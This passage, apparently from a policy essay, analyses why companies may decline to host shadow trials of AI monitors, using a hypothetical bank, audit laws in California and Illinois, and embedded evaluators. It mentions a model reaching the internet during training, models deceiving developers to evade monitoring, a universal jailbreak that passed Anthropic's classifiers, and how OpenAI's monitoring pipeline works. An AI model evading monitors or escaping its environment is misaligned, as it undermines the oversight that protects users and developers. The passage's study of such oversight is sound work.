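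The overhead of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers fell from 23.7% to an estimated 1% or so. The companies' figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's classifiers read exchanges between a user and a model, while OpenAI's system also investigates what agents do over long tasks. Both save money by running a cheaper check first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI's small classifiers screen a model's internal activity and send anything suspicious to a reviewing model, which can call in an investigating agent. The reviewing model also receives a random 5% of what the classifiers did not flag, to look for misses. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal use of its coding tool, Codex, skip the classifier screen, which presumably makes monitoring them more expensive.

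An operator may also accept using more compute to get a system that is easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. However, the smaller model then uses more compute overall.

Computing is a minor expense for the bank. If each of its 100,000 monthly conversations costs 5p to run, a 20% overhead adds £1,000 a month, whereas paying staff £30 an hour to label 10,000 conversations would cost about £10,000. Lawyers also have to agree a contract with the supplier, and engineers have to build the feed and rehearse the rollback, which delays other work. OpenAI reports that its new security standards came at great cost and delayed its research, but much of that came from rebuilding the environments its models run in, which a shadow trial doesn't require.

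The bank also has secrets to protect. The supplier's engineers might learn which refunds the assistant approves without a human check, and a fraudster would pay for that information. AI developers have the same worry about outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings, who told Reuters that information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

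Finally, a successful monitor reveals faults in the host's own AI system. Before the trial, the bank could honestly say it didn't know that the assistant disclosed balances. If it learns this from the shadow log and does nothing, an injured customer has a much stronger case. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) creates a similar problem for developers, who must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A new monitor might be the only way to discover this, so a developer that never runs one may have nothing to report. However, the harm can still happen without a monitor, and a court may decide that a careful company would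 have looked.

### Why a worthwhile trial may find no host

The bank's decision depends on six amounts. Let *b* be what the bank itself gains from the result, *R* any reward for hosting and *F* any penalty for refusing. Let *C* be the cost of running the trial, *K* the expected loss from leaked secrets and data, and *L* the expected fines and claims over faults that the trial reveals. Hosting pays if

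*b* + *R* + *F* > *C* + *K* + *L*

Suppose 20 banks use similar assistants and a reliable result is worth £50,000 to each, or £1 million in total. The trial costs one bank £150,000 to run, plus £20,000 in expected losses from leaks and £30,000 in expected fines and claims. Without a reward or penalty, the bank would spend £200,000 to gain £50,000, so it refuses, even though the 20 banks together would gain £800,000 after costs. Society would gain slightly more, because some of the £30,000 would compensate customers harmed by the assistant.

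If the banks shared the cost equally, each would pay £10,000 for a result worth £50,000. Each would still prefer the others to pay, so somebody has to organise the arrangement. Sharing the cost also makes sense only if the result applies to other banks. If their customers and assistants differed so much that the result was worth only £5,000 to each of the other 19, the total benefit would be £145,000. That is less than the £200,000 cost, so the host's refusal would be sensible for everyone.

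A developer that tests its own monitor on its own agents is in a better position, because it reveals no secrets to a supplier and gains a lot if the monitor stops an agent from attacking another company. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how a model reached the internet during training in September. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. This case is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident because it happened live.

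Each incentive affects a different part of the bank's sum:

| Incentive | What it changes | Effect on the bank's shortfall of £150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid pilot or public grant | Raises *R* | Closes it if the payment is above £150,000 |
| Relief from fines | Lowers *L* | Saves at most £30,000 |
| Legal protection for researchers | Lowers the tester's risk | None, unless the host also gets protection |
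| Bug bounty | Lowers *C* | Saves some testing costs, since the bank pays only for faults found |
| Procurement or insurance condition | Raises *R* or *F* | Depends on the value of the contract or discount |
| Mandatory audit | Raises *F* | None, unless a trial counts towards the audit |

On these invented figures, complete legal immunity would still leave the bank £120,000 short, so money would help it more. Immunity could matter more than money to a large developer that faces lawsuits over serious harm.

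### Payments, protection and insurance

The simplest incentive is for the supplier to pay the bank, or to provide the monitor and its engineers free of charge, since the supplier keeps much of the benefit. But a supplier that pays may expect to influence the result, and a small firm may not have £150,000. Public money could cover the bank's shortfall instead. In Britain, AISI has offered grants of up to £200,000 for AI safety research, which would be enough if the terms let researchers pass the money on to a host. Paying hosts would show whether money is the main obstacle, which funding research alone can't do.

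Sandboxes can reduce the risk of fines, as the EU's does, but injured people can still claim damages. The best evidence that companies value sandboxes comes from finance. Economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms which entered the FCA's original sandbox for financial technology later raised about 15% more capital than comparable firms. Investors evidently valued participation, which gives companies a reason to join, but the finding does not show that the sandbox made products safer.

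Protection for good-faith researchers began with computer security. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for unsafe behaviour rather than security flaws. Researchers have therefore proposed a *safe harbour* for AI testing, a promise that people who follow agreed rules won't be sued or lose their accounts. There is little evidence yet of how much extra testing such promises produce. They could help an outsider probe the bank's assistant with a new evaluation tool, but they don't reduce the bank's liability for what the outsider finds.

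Bug bounties pay people who find faults, and Anthropic has used one to test a monitor. In a public challenge in February 2025, it invited people to get past the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for almost any forbidden question. This is good evidence that bounties find attacks a monitor misses, but it doesn't show what share of attacks the monitor catches, because the participants chose what to try. Nor does it measure how often the monitor blocks innocent questions, because nobody earns a prize for reporting those. The bank could add a smaller prize for wrongful blocks. It should run the contest on a copy of the assistant, because a bounty on the live one would encourage people to try to extract customers' account balances.

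Buyers and insurers could also make monitoring a condition of doing business. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions and to monitor it afterwards, which creates demand for monitors. Cyber insurance is a private-sector precedent. As ransomware claims rose around 2021, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which means customers need more than a password to log in. But insurers already trusted that control. If they demand an established AI monitor in the same way, a bank that switches to an unproven one may lose cover. Insurers could avoid this by giving a discount to banks that keep the established monitor running and share the results of a shadow trial of the new one. The insurer would then receive data on losses that it can't get any other way.

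### California and Illinois: audits, with no shield

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for approving independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one, and Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in a California Senate press release.

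Supporters of such schemes often expect a legal shield to attract companies, and early drafts of SB 813 offered one. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one draft would have let a developer defend itself against a claim by showing that its AI system had a certificate. A later draft only presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could try to disprove this. The final law has neither protection. In a case about harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a judge or jury may consider it and still find against the company.

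Even this limited benefit favours established methods. The bank could point to an audit that followed an identified standard, but a shadow trial of a new monitor would not normally be such an audit. Applicants must describe the technologies and measures they propose to use, and the agency must revise its criteria as technology develops. An approved organisation could therefore use a new evaluation tool in its work if the agency accepts its reasons, but it would get no extra credit under the law for doing so.

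The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". That exception could matter a great deal for monitors, since participants in NIST's workshops knew of no trusted standards for them. An auditor might use an unproven tool where no standard exists, but would have to explain the basis for any claims about its accuracy and list the audit's limitations. Once a standard exists, the clause on standards gives auditors a reason to keep to it.

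Illinois goes further because its audits are compulsory. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the comparable laws in California and New York have no such requirement. The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, not to a bank that only uses such a model. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the law sets civil penalties but does not let private individuals sue under it.

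The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework it has published. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have access to all the materials it reasonably needs. If the framework promises that outsiders will test a monitor on live traffic, the auditor should check that they did, which gives the developer a reason to finish a trial it has announced. The Illinois General Assembly requires frameworks to explain how the developer uses outsiders to assess the effectiveness of its safeguards, and a trial of a monitor would fit in that explanation. But the developer writes the framework and takes on less risk by promising less, so the audit may also discourage it from announcing a trial.

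It is also unclear who could do this work. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, a column in the accountancy publication CPA Practice Advisor, points out that the law requires competent auditors but does not specify who they will be. If few people are qualified, mandatory audits may even take staff away from experimental trials for a while.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company and examine its safety practices. On 29 September leaders of both companies and other large developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. A week later, the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* observed that the companies still had considerable control over what outsiders could see, which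 risks they investigated and what the public learned. A developer could apparently keep its promise with a conventional audit, without letting anyone try a new tool.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that standard. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

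The most substantial step so far came on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A source said Anthropic had since become more open in the talks.

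Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. METR is in the highest tier, but even it can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The restriction on customer data protects users, but it also limits any test of a monitor. METR could compare a monitor's verdicts with the actions of Anthropic's internal agents, but it couldn't search customers' conversations for unsafe ones that the monitor had missed.

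In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a company like Anthropic and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He compares them with the teams of examiners who work full time inside large banks. Six people could manage a narrower task, such as planting 300 unsafe cases in the traffic of one internal monitor and counting how many it catches.

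### Lenient tools and friendly graders

A bank that chooses its own monitor may choose one that finds little. Suppose it runs five monitors on last month's conversations and keeps the one with the fewest flags. That monitor saves reviewers time and reveals few faults, but it may well have the lowest recall. This can happen even if the bank is honest, because a monitor that raises few flags also looks accurate.

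An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. A team that included the economist Esther Duflo worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Similarly, the 20 banks could pay into a common fund, and an independent panel could choose which monitoring tool each bank tests. A bank could still reject a tool on security grounds if it gave a written reason.

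Suppliers that grade their own tools create a similar problem, as in the trial of Nous, whose developer reviewed the flags himself. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating systems they helped to build or run, but the rule covers only audits required for compliance with state law. A bank can write the same rule into its contract and have someone other than the supplier keep the planted cases and count how many the tool catches.

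Independence is harder to achieve when the evaluator needs the developer's resources. To investigate the Hugging Face incident, METR used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI, and the model it used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* gives these details second-hand. The credits don't show that OpenAI influenced the findings, but an evaluator that relies on such gifts could lose them if its report is harsh. The developer could remove much of that pressure by paying in advance into a fund it can't withdraw from. Using another company's model would help with the technical part of the problem. California's SB 813 and the Illinois law both let auditors accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the results.

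Companies can also take part for the publicity and announce only good news. If 20 banks each test a monitor that has no effect, using the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find an apparent benefit. A supplier that publishes only that result can truthfully say that a bank tested its tool and found that it worked. To prevent this, each bank should register the trial publicly before it starts and publish the result whatever it is. Medicine already has such rules for many trials, but many sponsors still report late, so the bank's contract should let an outside body publish the result if the bank and supplier don't. The bank should also state that hosting the trial is not evidence that its assistant is safe.

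Legal protection has its own risk, since a company that can't be punished for a fault has less reason to prevent it. Aviation has handled this by protecting people only when they report. American pilots who report a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people in aviation are willing to use the system, but the number of reports doesn't show how many accidents it has prevented.

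A regulator could offer a host similar terms. The bank would escape fines for a fault the trial revealed if it reported the fault within ten days and fixed it by an agreed date. It would still have to compensate customers, so it would still have a reason to prevent faults. If the bank reported in January that its assistant was disclosing balances and had not fixed the problem by March, it would lose this protection.
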